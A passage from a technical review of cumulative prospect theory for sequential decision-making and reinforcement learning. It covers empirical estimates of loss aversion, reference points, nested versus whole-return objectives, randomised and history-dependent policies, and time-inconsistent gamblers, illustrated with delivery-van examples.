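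When fitting the parameters, Rieger, Wang and Hens left out two of the lotteries because the standard form of CPT handles lotteries of that kind poorly. In one of them, 20% of the answers violated dominance, compared with an average of less than 2% for the others. Even without these two lotteries, the estimates for five countries were not robust. The survey is good evidence that a single set of parameters does not fit everyone, but weaker evidence for the parameters of any particular country, especially since the participants were mostly young.

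The same researchers measured loss aversion more simply, as the ratio of the gain people demanded to the loss it had to offset. A 2018 outline of Wang, Rieger and Hens's *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion* gives an average ratio of 2.0 across countries, with 7.5 in Georgia and about 1 in Luxembourg, Bosnia and Tanzania.

Pension fund investments provide a way to check questionnaire estimates of loss aversion. Xie, Hwang and Pantelous (2017), in *Loss Aversion around the World*, inferred loss aversion from how funds in 31 OECD countries divided their money between shares, bonds and other assets. The average was 1.74, with a standard deviation of 0.64 between countries. The agreement with the surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because their solution for the portfolio holds only when the exponent of the value function is above 1. Such an exponent implies that people seek risk with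 gains and avoid it with losses, the opposite of the curvature in CPT.

Whether such differences matter depends on the options. The delivery van's third route returned $31, $131 or $181, and with the other parameters at their standard values, its CPT value relative to the ring road's $81 is 27.36 − 8.04λ. The route therefore beats the ring road for every λ below about 3.4, which includes all the averages above. A loss aversion as high as Georgia's would reverse the choice. Finding the parameter value at which the choice changes is often easier than estimating the parameter precisely.

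### Is loss aversion typical?

The most direct challenge to a λ of about 2 comes from Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*. They offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a real bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Someone with λ above 0.83 should refuse it (if felt value is otherwise proportional to money). On average, 87 economists and other experts predicted that 30% would accept, but 60% did. Among 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh, 28% accepted.

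They then estimated λ for each person. In three surveys of the general population, with 3,000 participants in total, 57%, 47% and 55% were "loss tolerant" (λ below 1). Among students, the proportions were 32%, 22% and 16%. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, and college-educated Americans under 35 resembled the students.

A general taste for gambling does not explain this. When no loss was possible, only 39% of the representative sample preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a sure $5.90. Chapman and colleagues also tried a model in which participants behaved as if they could not really lose their own money, but it fitted the choices very poorly.

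They suggest that the earlier results reflect who took part and what they were asked. In Imai and colleagues' collection, for instance, 80% of the estimates of curvature and weighting come from university students. Some experiments offered a wider range of gains than of losses, which can inflate λ, and others did not separate loss aversion from a preference for keeping what one has. A well-known Dutch study offered its general-population sample 56 lotteries, none of which lost money on average, so nobody could show much loss tolerance. *Prospect theory in multiple price list experiments* adds that estimates of loss aversion are especially sensitive to framing and to the assumed form of the value function.

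On the other hand, Brown and colleagues found that few features of study design made much difference to the mean. Chapman and colleagues' stakes were also small, and a person who barely minds losing $12 may still be very averse to losing a month's wages. Even so, their result rules out treating 2.25 as a fact about people in general. A system that used this value to serve the American public would overestimate the dislike of small losses at least twofold for about half of its users.

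### Why the parameters are hard to separate

Each choice depends on several parameters at once, so different combinations can explain the same answer. The median subject in 1992 wanted a prize of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. If a is the exponent, indifference means that λw⁻(0.5)100^a = w⁺(0.5)202^a, or

λ = [w⁺(0.5)/w⁻(0.5)] × 2.02^a.

The value of λ now depends on what the analyst assumes about the rest:

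| Exponent a | Probability weighting | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.02 |
| 0.88 | none | 1.86 |
| 0.88 | Tversky–Kahneman (0.61 and 0.69) | 1.72 |
| 0.67 | Tversky–Kahneman (0.61 and 0.69) | 1.48 |

A λ from one paper is therefore best used with that paper's exponents. Combining Brown and colleagues' average loss aversion with Imai and colleagues' average curvature may produce parameters that fit neither body of data.

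Curvature and probability weighting can also explain the same choices. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p and otherwise nothing, and its cash equivalent is c. Then c^a = w(p)x^a, so w(p) = (c/x)^a. Whatever exponent a the analyst picks, some set of weights will fit all such gambles perfectly. The median subject valued an even chance of $100 at $36, which could reflect a weight of 0.36 with no curvature, or an undistorted weight of 0.5 with an exponent of 0.68.

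To separate the two, the analyst must either assume a formula for w or use gambles with two different prizes. The median subject valued an even chance of $50 or $100 at $71. With no curvature, this implies a weight of (71 − 50)/50 = 0.42, not the 0.36 implied by the first answer. The two answers agree only when the exponent a is about 0.81 and the weight about 0.44. An error of a dollar is well within the noise of such experiments, but a second answer of $72 would have given an exponent of 0.76, and $70 would have given 0.87.

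Using separate exponents for gains and losses also makes λ depend on the unit of money, as Brown and colleagues point out. With Imai and colleagues' average exponents of 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, a loss of y dollars counts λy^0.04 times as much as an equal gain. This ratio is λ at one dollar and 1.2λ at a hundred. A designer who switched from dollars to cents and left λ unchanged would unintentionally make the system 20% more loss-averse.

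When parameters vary together, taking the median of each can produce a combination that no user has. If three users have exponents of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and loss aversion of 2, 1 and 3 respectively, the medians are 0.8 and 2, which match none of them. The parameters also can't be replaced by one number for how cautious a person is, because there is no single trait of caution. In the 1992 data, subjects' willingness to gamble on likely gains was almost unrelated to their attitude to unlikely losses, with correlations of around 0.05.

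### Fitting one user's choices

A system that works for one person can be fitted to that person. The simplest method is to collect choices between gambles and sure amounts, and search for the parameters that make those choices most probable. Because people make mistakes, the model needs a rule that allows for them. For example, the probability of accepting a gamble can be

1 / (1 + exp(−sD)),

where D is the gamble's CPT value minus that of the sure amount, and s measures how consistently the user follows the values. At D = 0 the user is equally likely to accept or refuse.

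Chapman and colleagues have a computer choose each question based on the earlier answers, because long questionnaires are tedious and a fixed list wastes many questions on choices with obvious answers. The computer starts by treating all values of λ from 0.1 to 4.5 and of the exponent from 0.2 to 1.7 as equally probable. It then offers the choice expected to be most informative, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and repeats this for 20 questions. Some questions contain only gains and others only losses, which helps to estimate the exponent. Gambles that mix gains and losses then identify λ.

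For example, suppose that the user's λ is equally likely to be 0.7 or 2, that felt value is proportional to money and that s is 0.5. The even chance of winning $10 or losing $12 is worth 5 − 6λ, which is 0.8 if λ is 0.7 and −7 if λ is 2. The user would accept with probability 0.60 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. If the user accepts, the probability that λ is 0.7 rises from 50% to 95%. If the user refuses, it falls to 29%. Neither answer rules out either value of λ, so later choices can correct the estimate if the user chose by mistake.

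In simulations, this method recovered parameters more accurately than established methods, particularly for people who often make mistakes. The estimates of λ were as stable over six months as those of risk aversion. Outside the survey, loss-tolerant people gambled more and held more of their assets in shares. This evidence matters because a designer needs the parameters to hold in situations that the questions did not cover. But the 20 questions provide estimates of only λ and the exponent. A full CPT objective also requires γ and δ, and fitting them would take choices at high and low probabilities, for gains and losses separately.

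### Choosing the reference point

Researchers who use questionnaires usually don't estimate the reference point. Chapman and colleagues, like most experimenters, set it at zero, meaning no change in the participant's money. A trained system may have several possible reference points, and the choice among them can matter more than any other parameter.

The van's owner could set the reference point at the status quo before the delivery, when no money has come in, or at the performance of an existing system, as in the traffic-light experiment. The owner could also use expected earnings. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin developed a theory with expectations as the reference point, and Xie and colleagues cite them for the view that expectations explain investors' behaviour better than the status quo does. The reference point could also be a goal, such as collecting the full $100.

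Of the two original routes, the ring road returns a sure $81, and the tunnel returns $100 with probability 0.85 and nothing otherwise. With the standard parameters, their CPT values are as follows.

| Reference point | Ring road | Tunnel | Cash equivalent of the tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (status quo) | 47.8 | 37.6 | $61.70 |
| $81 (existing system uses the ring road) | 0 | −14.6 | $72.60 |
| $85 (forecast) | −7.6 | −17.2 | $74.90 |
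| $100 (goal) | −30.0 | −28.1 | $82.40 |

The preference switches from the ring road to the tunnel when the reference point rises above about $97, with the routes and the other parameters unchanged. At $81, the tunnel offers a gain of only $19 against a possible loss of $81, which loss aversion magnifies. At $100, the ring road is a sure loss of $19, and the tunnel is the only way to avoid a loss.

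The reference point also determines whether λ affects the choice. With a reference point of $0, neither route can produce a loss, so λ has no effect. With a reference point of $100, neither can produce a gain, so λ multiplies both values and doesn't change their ranking. Estimating λ carefully therefore doesn't help if a system's returns all fall on one side of x₀. Published estimates of λ mostly describe changes from the status quo, so using them with a forecast or a goal as the reference point assumes that people feel the same about falling short of it.

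A reference point based on expected return can mislead an optimiser if it changes with the policy. The $85 in the table is a forecast that stays fixed during training. If the reference point is instead the average return of the system's current policy, every certain return has a value of zero, whether it is $81 or $1. The third route averages $126, and its CPT value relative to that average is about −20, so the system would prefer a sure $1 to a route that never pays less than $31. Xie and colleagues use expected wealth as the reference point, but they add expected wealth to the objective, which gives their investors a reason to want more of it. A designer who lets the reference point follow the policy needs a similar term.

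Changing x₀ or a also changes the scale of the score. Lepel and Barakat varied both in Bitcoin trading runs, so the CPT values from runs with different settings are not comparable. A gain of $100 has a felt value of 57.5 when a is 0.88 and 21.9 when it is 0.67. In the table, the same $81 has scores ranging from 47.8 to −30.0. Suppose one van learns to take the ring road under a reference point of $0 and another learns to take the tunnel under a reference point of $100. The first scores 47.8 and the second −28.1, even though the second earns $4 more on average. To compare them, a designer should score both policies under each of the two settings and also report the distribution of dollar returns.

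## Applying the distortion to the whole return or to each step

Tversky and Kahneman's theory assigns a value to a gamble that pays out once. For a sequence of decisions, the designer must also decide where to apply the distortion. One option is to take the CPT value of the whole return, as Prashanth and colleagues did. The other, nested CPT, works backwards from the end and applies the formula at each step to the next reward plus the value of what follows.

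Applying CPT to the whole return instead of to each step can change both the value of a policy and the ranking of policies. The plain average is the same either way, because an average of averages is the overall average.

### One chance split into stages

Suppose the owner of the delivery van bids for a contract worth $100. The bid has a 10% chance of being shortlisted and, if shortlisted, a 10% chance of winning. To isolate the effect of probability weighting, let felt value equal the dollar amount and use Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for gains, with γ = 0.61.

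If the distortion is applied to the whole return, the bid is worth $5.53, because the overall chance of winning $100 is 1% and w⁺(0.01) is about 0.055. If it is applied at each step, a shortlisted bid is worth w⁺(0.1) × 100 = $18.63, and the original bid is worth w⁺(0.1) × 18.63 = $3.47. Without distortion, the bid's expected payoff is $1.

The gap widens as the number of stages grows. In this table the overall chance of winning $100 is always 50%, but the bid must pass one, two or ten equally difficult stages.

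| Stages | Chance of passing each | Value of the whole | Nested value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $42.1 | $42.1 |
| 2 | 70.7% | $42.1 | $29.0 |
| 10 | 93.3% | $42.1 | $6.6 |

A nested value therefore depends on how finely a simulator divides time. If one simulator updates ten times a second and another once a second, the same risk on the road can get different values.

Nested CPT also loses the protection against dominated choices, at least for the total return. If both stages of the original bid have an 11% chance, the bid has a 1.21% chance of winning $100 and a nested value of $3.81. A rival single-stage contract with a 1% chance of winning $100 is worth $5.53, so the system would choose the rival despite its smaller chance of the same prize.

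### Why the whole return has no Bellman equation

The Bellman equation summarises everything that can happen after a state in one number, the value of that state. One number is not enough to compute the CPT value of the whole return. Once a bid is on the original shortlist, it has a 10% chance of $100, which has a CPT value of $18.63. A bid on a shortlist where every firm receives a sure $18.63 has the same CPT value. But if each bid first has a 10% chance of reaching its shortlist, the bid for the original contract is worth $5.53 and the bid for the sure payment is worth w⁺(0.1) × 18.63 = $3.47. A formula that uses only the shortlist value of $18.63 cannot produce both answers.

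The cause is that weighting is not linear in probabilities. An outcome's weight depends on the total chance of doing at least as well, including on branches that the run does not take, so a system cannot work out the weights inside one branch and then average the branches. (The same mismatch can make a system want to abandon its original plan halfway through, which the next section takes up.)

The value function alone does not cause this problem. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* shows that criteria which transform the total cost without distorting probabilities can be optimized using an ordinary Markov decision process with an extended state. With a value function, the system adds the running total of rewards to the state, applies the function once to the final total, and averages backwards as usual. Shi, Cui and Li's *Discrete-time behavioral portfolio selection under cumulative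 prospect theory* studies three models of multi-period investment and calls the two without probability weighting time consistent.

A designer can still optimise the whole return without a Bellman equation. Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues do this in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) for problems where the transition probabilities are known and the reward depends only on the final state. They represent every outcome distribution that a policy can produce, then search that set for the highest CPT value. Evaluating one fixed policy takes polynomial time, but their search over policies can take exponential time. When the probabilities are unknown, a designer can use the sample-based gradient method of Prashanth and colleagues.

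*Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (2018) notes that CPT-based measures have dynamic programming equations over both finite and infinite horizons. Those equations are for nested CPT, so they don't contradict the shortlist example.

### CPT inside the Bellman equation

Nested CPT restores the equation by changing the objective. Write V(s) for the value of state s, r for the next reward, s′ for the next state and d for the discount factor. The equation is

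V(s) = max over actions of C(r + dV(s′)),

where C is the CPT value over the possible rewards and next states. The ordinary Bellman equation has an average in place of C.

Risk measures were nested before the approach was used with CPT. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, derived equations with nested risk measures for problems that eventually stop, and tried them on the timing of an organ transplant. Lin (2013), in *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory*, studied which CPT-inspired criteria dynamic programming can handle. The criterion must have a recursive structure, and Lin points out that not every CPT criterion does. The thesis covers problems with a fixed number of steps, endless problems with discounting, and problems that eventually stop. Its examples include choosing between starting a business and taking a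 normal job, and comparing policies for an organ transplant. Lin and Marcus (2013) published part of this work as *Dynamic programming with non-convex risk-sensitive measures*.

With a fixed number of steps, the system can start at the last step and work backward. In an endless problem, it instead guesses a value for every state, applies the right-hand side of the equation to get new values, and repeats. This method needs a fixed point, a set of values that the operation leaves unchanged. If each round shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of guesses by at least a constant factor, the operation is a contraction, so it has exactly one fixed point and every starting guess converges to it.

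For the average, discounting guarantees that a change in all future values causes a smaller change in the present value. Raising all future values by $1 raises the present value by d dollars, where d is the discount factor and is less than 1. Under CPT the increase also depends on the slope of the value function. With the standard parameters, the slope for a loss of size y is 2.25 × 0.88 × y^(−0.12), which is above 1 for every loss smaller than about 297. Multiplying the slope by a discount factor of 0.9 brings it below 1 only for losses larger than about 123.

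A van that stays parked forever with no rewards or costs, for example, should have a value of zero, and zero satisfies the equation. But −397 also satisfies it, because a discounted future loss of 0.9 × 397 ≈ 357 has a felt size of 2.25 × 357^0.88 ≈ 397. If the initial guess is even slightly negative, each round of updates moves it closer to −397.

The trouble arises because the formula mixes units. It turns money into felt value, adds the next reward in money, and transforms the sum again. Without discounting, a sure gain of $100 after ten uneventful steps has a nested value of only 3.6, while a sure loss of $100 has a nested value of −473. A simple remedy is to convert the CPT value back into its cash equivalent at every step. The sure gain is then worth $100 however long the wait, and the parked van's only possible value is zero. The conversion does not remove the effect of splitting a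 chance into stages, because that effect comes from probability weighting.

According to Brihaye and colleagues, the earlier published proofs for nested CPT require either "b-bounded" rewards, whose growth is limited by a fixed function b, or a "uniformly transient" process, one that in effect leaves its temporary states within a bounded expected time under any policy.

### Q-learning with an S-shaped future

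Dynamic programming needs to know the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them by keeping an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action in each state, and correcting it after every step. Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, pass the estimated future through an S-shaped curve f:

Q ← Q + η[r + d f(Q′ − ξ) − Q].

Here Q′ is the estimate for the next state and the action chosen there, and η is the size of the correction. The small random noise ξ represents imperfect information and smooths the equations enough for the proofs to work.

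The algorithm implements only part of CPT. It averages f(Q′ − ξ) over next states using their true probabilities, so it leaves out probability weighting. The experiments use a logistic function for f, which is symmetric about its midpoint, so loss aversion is missing too. The algorithm amounts to a step-by-step version of expected utility with an S-shaped utility function.

Even so, the equation can have several solutions. It has exactly one if the slope of f stays below 1/d, a result that Borkar and Chandak take from *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011). With a steeper curve, the answer can depend on the initial guess. For example, suppose a single state pays 2 at every step and d = 0.8, so that its ordinary value is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, and suppose f rises steeply from 0 to 10 around a midpoint of 6. An initial estimate below 6 settles near 2, because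 f reduces the value of the future almost to zero, while an estimate above 6 settles near 10. Both answers satisfy the equation, and further training does not correct the lower one.

Borkar and Chandak proved that there is always a lowest and a highest solution, and that the differential equation describing the average course of learning settles at some solution from almost every start instead of cycling. In their simulations of randomly generated problems with up to 100 states and 100 actions, the algorithm always reached either the lowest or the highest solution. But a small problem they built by hand, with four states and rewards close to 2, has four stable solutions. Applying f to the current reward as well as the future pushed the high solution higher and the low one lower. Users of such a method can run it once from very low initial estimates and once from very high ones. If the results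 differ, the learned policy may partly reflect the initial estimates.

*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) avoids the problem by applying the CPT formula only when the simulated human picks an action. In its simulated games, ordinary Q-learning estimates average future payoffs. These estimates keep their usual Bellman equation, but the method optimises neither the CPT value of the whole return nor nested CPT, because the values it learns are averages.

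### Learning to avoid obstacles

Ramasubramanian and colleagues built probability weighting into the learning rule. Their method, CPT-SARSA, tries the chosen action several times from the same state. For each try, it adds the immediate cost to the discounted value of the state reached. It then sorts these sums, applies the decision weights, and moves its estimate for that action towards the result. A second method, CPT-Actor-Critic, learns the estimates the same way but stores the policy separately and updates it more slowly than the estimates.

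Repeated tries from the same state require a simulator or some other way to return to it. Training then continues from the sampled state with the lowest estimated cost rather than from a random one, so the system trains along unusually lucky paths.

The written definition and the algorithm also differ. The definition averages the values of the next states before applying CPT, which leaves only the immediate cost to distort. In the experiments, that cost is fixed for each grid cell, so the definition would involve no probability weighting. The algorithm does apply probability weighting to the next states, so the results are for nested CPT.

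The convergence proof also has a gap. It assumes that the value function's slope does not increase and that the weighting function's slope is bounded, but the tests use Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function, which is infinitely steep at 0 and 1. The assumptions do not limit how steep the value function may be. A function that doubles every amount would satisfy them, yet with d = 0.9 each round would enlarge differences by a factor of 1.8. The operation is still a contraction in the tests. Every cost is at least 1 and there is no loss aversion, so the slope of the value function never exceeds 0.88, and the weights add up to 1 because all outcomes are on the same side of the reference point.

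The task was to cross a grid while avoiding obstacles. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise ended in another neighbouring cell. An ordinary cell carried a penalty of 1. The smaller grid had one obstacle, with a penalty of 5, and both CPT methods avoided it in almost all of 100 runs, sometimes by taking a longer route with a higher total penalty. The larger grid had four obstacles, and the table gives the average number of visits per run.

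| Cost of the obstacle | Ordinary Q-learning | CPT-Actor-Critic | CPT-SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can learn little about CPT from these large differences. Ordinary Q-learning is meant to minimise the average discounted cost, but it incurred about 491 in obstacle costs per run, against about 2 for CPT-SARSA. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving through ordinary cells forever costs only 10 in total, the same as one visit to the lowest-cost obstacle. A system that had learned to minimise average cost would therefore have avoided the obstacles too. The most likely explanation is that the Q-learning baseline had not finished learning.

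Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT methods better match the behaviour of a human user. But their tests had no human participants, and all the costs were positive, so the tests did not involve the difference between gains and losses that motivated the work.

### Choosing between the two

The choice depends on when the person the system serves evaluates their gains and losses. Suppose the van's owner can accept up to 100 independent bets, each with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. With the standard parameters and a reference point of zero, one bet has a CPT value of about −14. A system using nested CPT refuses the last bet, which leaves a future worth zero, so it also refuses the one before, and so on back to the first. But the 100 bets together gain $5,000 on average and have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing money, so the CPT value of the total is strongly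 positive. An owner who looks only at the annual accounts would want the system to accept every bet, while one who suffers over every losing day might prefer it to refuse.

Brihaye and colleagues give a closer example. A coupon buys either a safe bet, with a 95% chance of winning €20, or a risky one that wins €50 with probability 0.51 and loses €5 with probability 0.44. They calculate that the safe bet has the higher CPT value, 11.07 against 10.19, although its average is lower. Someone with two coupons who judged each bet separately would therefore choose the safe bet both times. Maximising the CPT value of the total instead leads to one bet of each kind. With the standard parameters, nested CPT also selects one of each, but it always puts the risky bet first. The remaining coupon is then worth about 11, which more than covers a €5 loss, so nested CPT doesn't treat that outcome as a loss.

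Applying the distortion to the whole return is better when one result matters at the end, such as whether a parcel arrives on time or how much a year's deliveries earn. It is also safer when the division into steps is only a feature of the software, because changing that division leaves the value unchanged. However, the optimisation problem is harder, and the system may have to stick to a plan it would no longer choose.

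Nested CPT makes more sense when each stage matters to the person in its own right. A patient in long-term treatment, for example, experiences every month of it and may reconsider each time. The steps should then match the times when the person reassesses their situation, and the reference point should define what counts as a loss at that stage. Nested CPT also suits tasks with no natural end, where there may never be a complete return to evaluate. It is a poor choice if the only reason is that the Bellman equation makes training easier, because the nested problem can have a different best policy from the whole-return problem.

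Some tasks may not need the distortion at either level. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) trained an ordinary Q-learning system for 500,000 runs in simulations where catastrophic states ended the run. The system maximised average reward, yet its learned values formed an S-shaped curve that was steeper for losses than for gains. If people's caution in a task comes from a danger of ruin that the simulation already includes, adding loss aversion to the objective would count that danger twice.

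## Choosing a policy class: randomness, memory and commitment

When the objective is the average return over a fixed number of steps, there is always a best policy that assigns one fixed action to each state and time step, so a designer can search only among these simple policies. When the objective is the CPT value of the whole return, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, and its choices may have to depend on the reward collected so far. A plan that is best at the start may also stop being best partway through the run.

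### When a coin toss beats both options

Lepel and Barakat prove the need for randomness with a single decision. Option A pays 1 for certain, and option B pays 1.5 or nothing with even chances. Felt value equals the payoff, and the weighting function is

w(x) = 5x for x up to 0.1,

w(x) = 0.5 + (5/9)(x − 0.1) for larger x.

Always choosing A has a CPT value of 1. Always choosing B has a value of 1.5 × w(0.5) = 13/12, or about 1.083.

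Now suppose the system chooses B with probability p and A otherwise. It receives at least 1 with probability 1 − p/2, and it receives 1.5 with probability p/2. The CPT value is therefore w(1 − p/2) + 0.5 w(p/2), which works out as

1 + 35p/36 for p up to 0.2,

11/9 − 5p/36 for p above 0.2.

The value rises until p = 0.2 and falls after that, so the best policy takes the gamble 20% of the time. Its value is 43/36, or about 1.194, which is higher than the value of either fixed choice.

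The turning point is a 10% chance of getting 1.5, where the slope of the weighting function drops from 5 to 5/9. Each additional percentage point of chance at 1.5 lowers the chance of getting at least 1 by one percentage point. Below 10%, this exchange adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 units of value for every 5/9 it removes, but above 10% it adds only 0.5 × 5/9, half of what it removes.

This effect requires probability weighting. Without it, the value of choosing B with probability p is (1 − p) times the value of A plus p times the value of B. This is linear in p, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1, whatever the value function. In this example the average return is 1 − p/4, so a system that maximised it would never gamble.

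Unusually, Lepel and Barakat's weighting function is steep near zero but not near 1, so giving up certainty lowers a policy's value only slightly. Tversky and Kahneman's function is steep at both ends, and with the standard parameters the best policy in the same example is to take the sure 1. Randomising can still help when neither option is certain. Suppose the delivery van can take a job with a 50% chance of paying $100 or one with a 10% chance of paying $250. With the standard parameters and a reference point of zero, the values are as follows.

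| Policy | Chance of at least $100 | Chance of $250 | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the $100 job | 50% | 0% | 24.2 |
| Always the $250 job | 10% | 10% | 24.0 |
| Fair coin toss between them | 30% | 5% | 27.7 |

The mixture does so well because halving the chance of the $250 prize from 10% to 5% reduces the prize's weight by only about 29%.

Prashanth and colleagues had already pointed out that the best policy for a CPT objective need not be deterministic, citing an organ-transplant example in Lin's thesis. This matters in practice because engineers often train a random policy and then have the deployed system always take the most probable action. In Lepel and Barakat's example, this would turn the best policy into one that always chooses A, reducing the value from 1.194 to 1.

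Some people deliberately choose at random. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (Hu, Obłój and Zhou, 2021) cites experiments in which subjects answered the same question three times in a row and often switched answers. A significant portion were willing to pay for a coin toss to decide. But the suggested motives include avoiding responsibility and regret, which have nothing to do with CPT, so this is weak evidence that people want the particular mixtures the formula gives.

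Some of those mixtures are attractive only because the weighting curves for gains and losses are being used far outside the range in which Tversky and Kahneman fitted them. For example, Hu and colleagues show that a gambler who would refuse a single fair $1 bet may accept it if the toss of a biased coin first decides whether to play. With the standard parameters, the coin must lead to the bet less than about once in 13,000 tosses. At such probabilities, the weighting function for gains exceeds the one for losses by more than a factor of 2.25, which outweighs loss aversion. Even with the best coin, the arrangement is worth less than a hundredth of a cent to the gambler.

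### What the policy has to remember

The value function makes memory necessary even without probability weighting. Suppose the van's owner aims to earn $100 in a day, and the last job offers either a sure $20 or an even chance of $50 or nothing. If the van has earned $80, the sure $20 reaches the goal and has a felt value of zero, while the gamble averages −5.7. If it has earned only $50, the sure $20 leaves a loss of $30, with a felt value of −44.9, while the gamble averages −35.2. The best action therefore depends on the money earned so far, even though the van, the job and the time are the same.

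The remedy is to extend the state to include the running total, as Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder's *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* does. A deterministic policy is then sufficient for expected utility, as Lepel and Barakat explain. The running total is unnecessary only when the utility function is linear or exponential. With an exponential function, money already collected multiplies all remaining differences in utility by the same factor, so it does not change which action is best.

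Probability weighting removes that exception. In a second example by Lepel and Barakat, a first step pays 1 or nothing with even chances, whatever the system does. It then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or nothing. The value function is exponential, 1 − exp(−x/2), and the weighting function is the one from their first example. These are the CPT values of five policies:

| When the system gambles | CPT value |
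|---|---|
| Never | 0.566 |
| Always | 0.596 |
| 40% of the time, ignoring the first reward | 0.616 |
| Always after a first reward of 1, otherwise never | 0.617 |
| 40% of the time after a first reward of 1, otherwise never | 0.625 |

The third policy is the best of those that ignore the first reward, and the last is the best overall. The last policy gambles after an early gain because only then can the total reach 3. It gambles just often enough to give that total a 10% chance, the probability at which the weighting function flattens. After an early zero, gambling would risk the first unit of reward for a less valuable second one.

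Lepel and Barakat prove that a system needs only the current state, the time step and the reward collected so far to choose its actions, so it need not remember every state, action and reward. Their proof converts any policy that uses the whole history into one that uses only these three facts.

Suppose the van can reach the depot at noon with $80 either by doing small jobs all morning or by doing one large job. Of the runs that reach this point, 70% involve small jobs and 30% a large one. The original policy then gambles only after a large job. The replacement policy gambles 30% of the time, regardless of how the van earned the money.

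The same averaging gives the replacement policy its action probabilities for every state, time and running total. The two policies then produce the same distribution of states and totals at every step, which follows by induction:

1. At the start, the state has the same distribution under both policies and the total is zero.
2. If the distributions match at one step, the replacement policy takes each action equally often from each combination of state and total. The next state depends only on the present state and action, and the next total is the present total plus the new reward. The distributions therefore also match at the following step.
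3. At the end, the total return has the same distribution under both policies, so it has the same CPT value.

The argument applies to every criterion that depends only on the distribution of the total return. But the replacement policy can be random even when the original was not, as in the van example, so a designer who adds the running total and forbids randomness may lose value. Hu and colleagues describe a related result for gambling. A random rule that depends only on the present position can match any deterministic rule that depends on the whole history. The reverse is false, and the best random rule can be strictly better.

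A neural network can easily take the running total and the time as inputs. A method that stores a separate entry for each state needs many more entries, because the same state can occur with many different totals.

### A plan that stops being best

Suppose a system has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and otherwise receives nothing. With the standard parameters, the subjective values of $3,000 and $4,000 are 1,148 and 1,478.

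Before the first stage, the system compares a 25% chance of $3,000 with a 20% chance of $4,000. The weights are 0.291 and 0.261, so planning to take the sure sum is worth 334 and planning to gamble is worth 386, which makes gambling the better plan. If the system then reaches the choice, the sure $3,000 is better by the same formula, because it has a weight of 1 and is worth 1,148, while the 80% chance of $4,000 has a weight of 0.607 and is worth 898.

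This reversal is an example of time inconsistency. The gamble is preferable when its decision weight divided by the sure sum's is above 1,148/1,478, or 0.78. Evaluated from the start, the ratio is 0.90, which favors the gamble, but at the choice it is 0.61, which favors the sure sum. With undistorted probabilities the ratio would be 0.8 at both times, so expected utility never produces this kind of reversal.

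Random policies have the same problem. In Lepel and Barakat's first example, the best plan is to toss a coin that selects the gamble 20% of the time. After the toss, the selected option is worth 1 or 13/12, which is less than the 43/36 that another toss is worth. A system that recalculated after each toss would therefore keep tossing and never choose.

### Gamblers who cannot leave

The economist Nicholas Barberis showed in 2012 how time inconsistency could affect a gambler in a casino. The gambler can make up to five fair $1 bets and leave after any of them. The reference point is the gambler's wealth on arrival. In the case Barberis discussed, a is 0.95, λ is 1.5 and both weighting exponents are 0.5.

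A single bet has a CPT value of −0.18, so the gambler would refuse it if no others followed. But suppose the gambler plans to leave after losing the first bet, and otherwise to stay until the winnings return to zero or the five bets run out. This plan loses $1 half the time and never more than that, and it wins $3 or $5 one time in eight. Because CPT gives extra weight to the rare large wins, the plan has a value of 0.337, so the gambler takes the first bet.

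Now the gambler loses the first bet. Leaving means a sure loss of $1, which has a felt size of 1.5. Another bet offers an even chance of returning to zero or being down $2. The $2 loss has a weight of 0.354 and a felt size of 2.90, so the bet counts as a loss of only 1.02, and the gambler stays.

The same extra bet looked like a mistake from the entrance because it would have replaced a 50% chance of losing $1, which counts for 0.53, with a 25% chance of losing $2, which counts for 0.78. The only change since then is that the first loss is now certain.

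Barberis tried more than 8,000 combinations of parameters in his model of gambling. The gamblers typically planned to leave when losing and continue when winning, but those who were unaware that their preferences would change did the opposite.

Hu and colleagues extended the model to longer visits by allowing random decisions. This makes the problem much easier to solve, because any mixture of two achievable distributions is then achievable too, and a computer can search for the best distribution directly. Barberis's method of comparing every possible strategy took 27 hours for seven bets on their computer and would have taken an estimated 300 days for eight. Hu and colleagues' method took less than six minutes for eight bets and about seven hours for 50. In the five-bet example, random decisions raised the CPT value only from 0.33694 to 0.33696. Hu and colleagues also found that, with up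 to 20 bets, an unaware gambler who entered the casino never stopped while losing.

Ebert and Strack proved a more extreme result in *Until the Bitter End*. If gains and losses build up continuously and there is no deadline, an unaware CPT gambler never stops, even in a game with a large average loss. If bankruptcy is possible, the gambler plays until it happens.

The mechanism is a preference for small gambles with a rare, relatively large prize. Suppose someone who can make fair $1 bets plans to stop when down $1 or up $99. The chance of winning is 1%, so the average gain is zero. With the standard parameters, and the gambler's present wealth as the reference point, this plan has a CPT value of about 1.03. If the prize were only $80 at the same odds, the gamble would lose 19 cents on average but still have a CPT value of 0.49. Once down $1, the gambler is supposed to stop, but a new plan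 of the same kind is now attractive.

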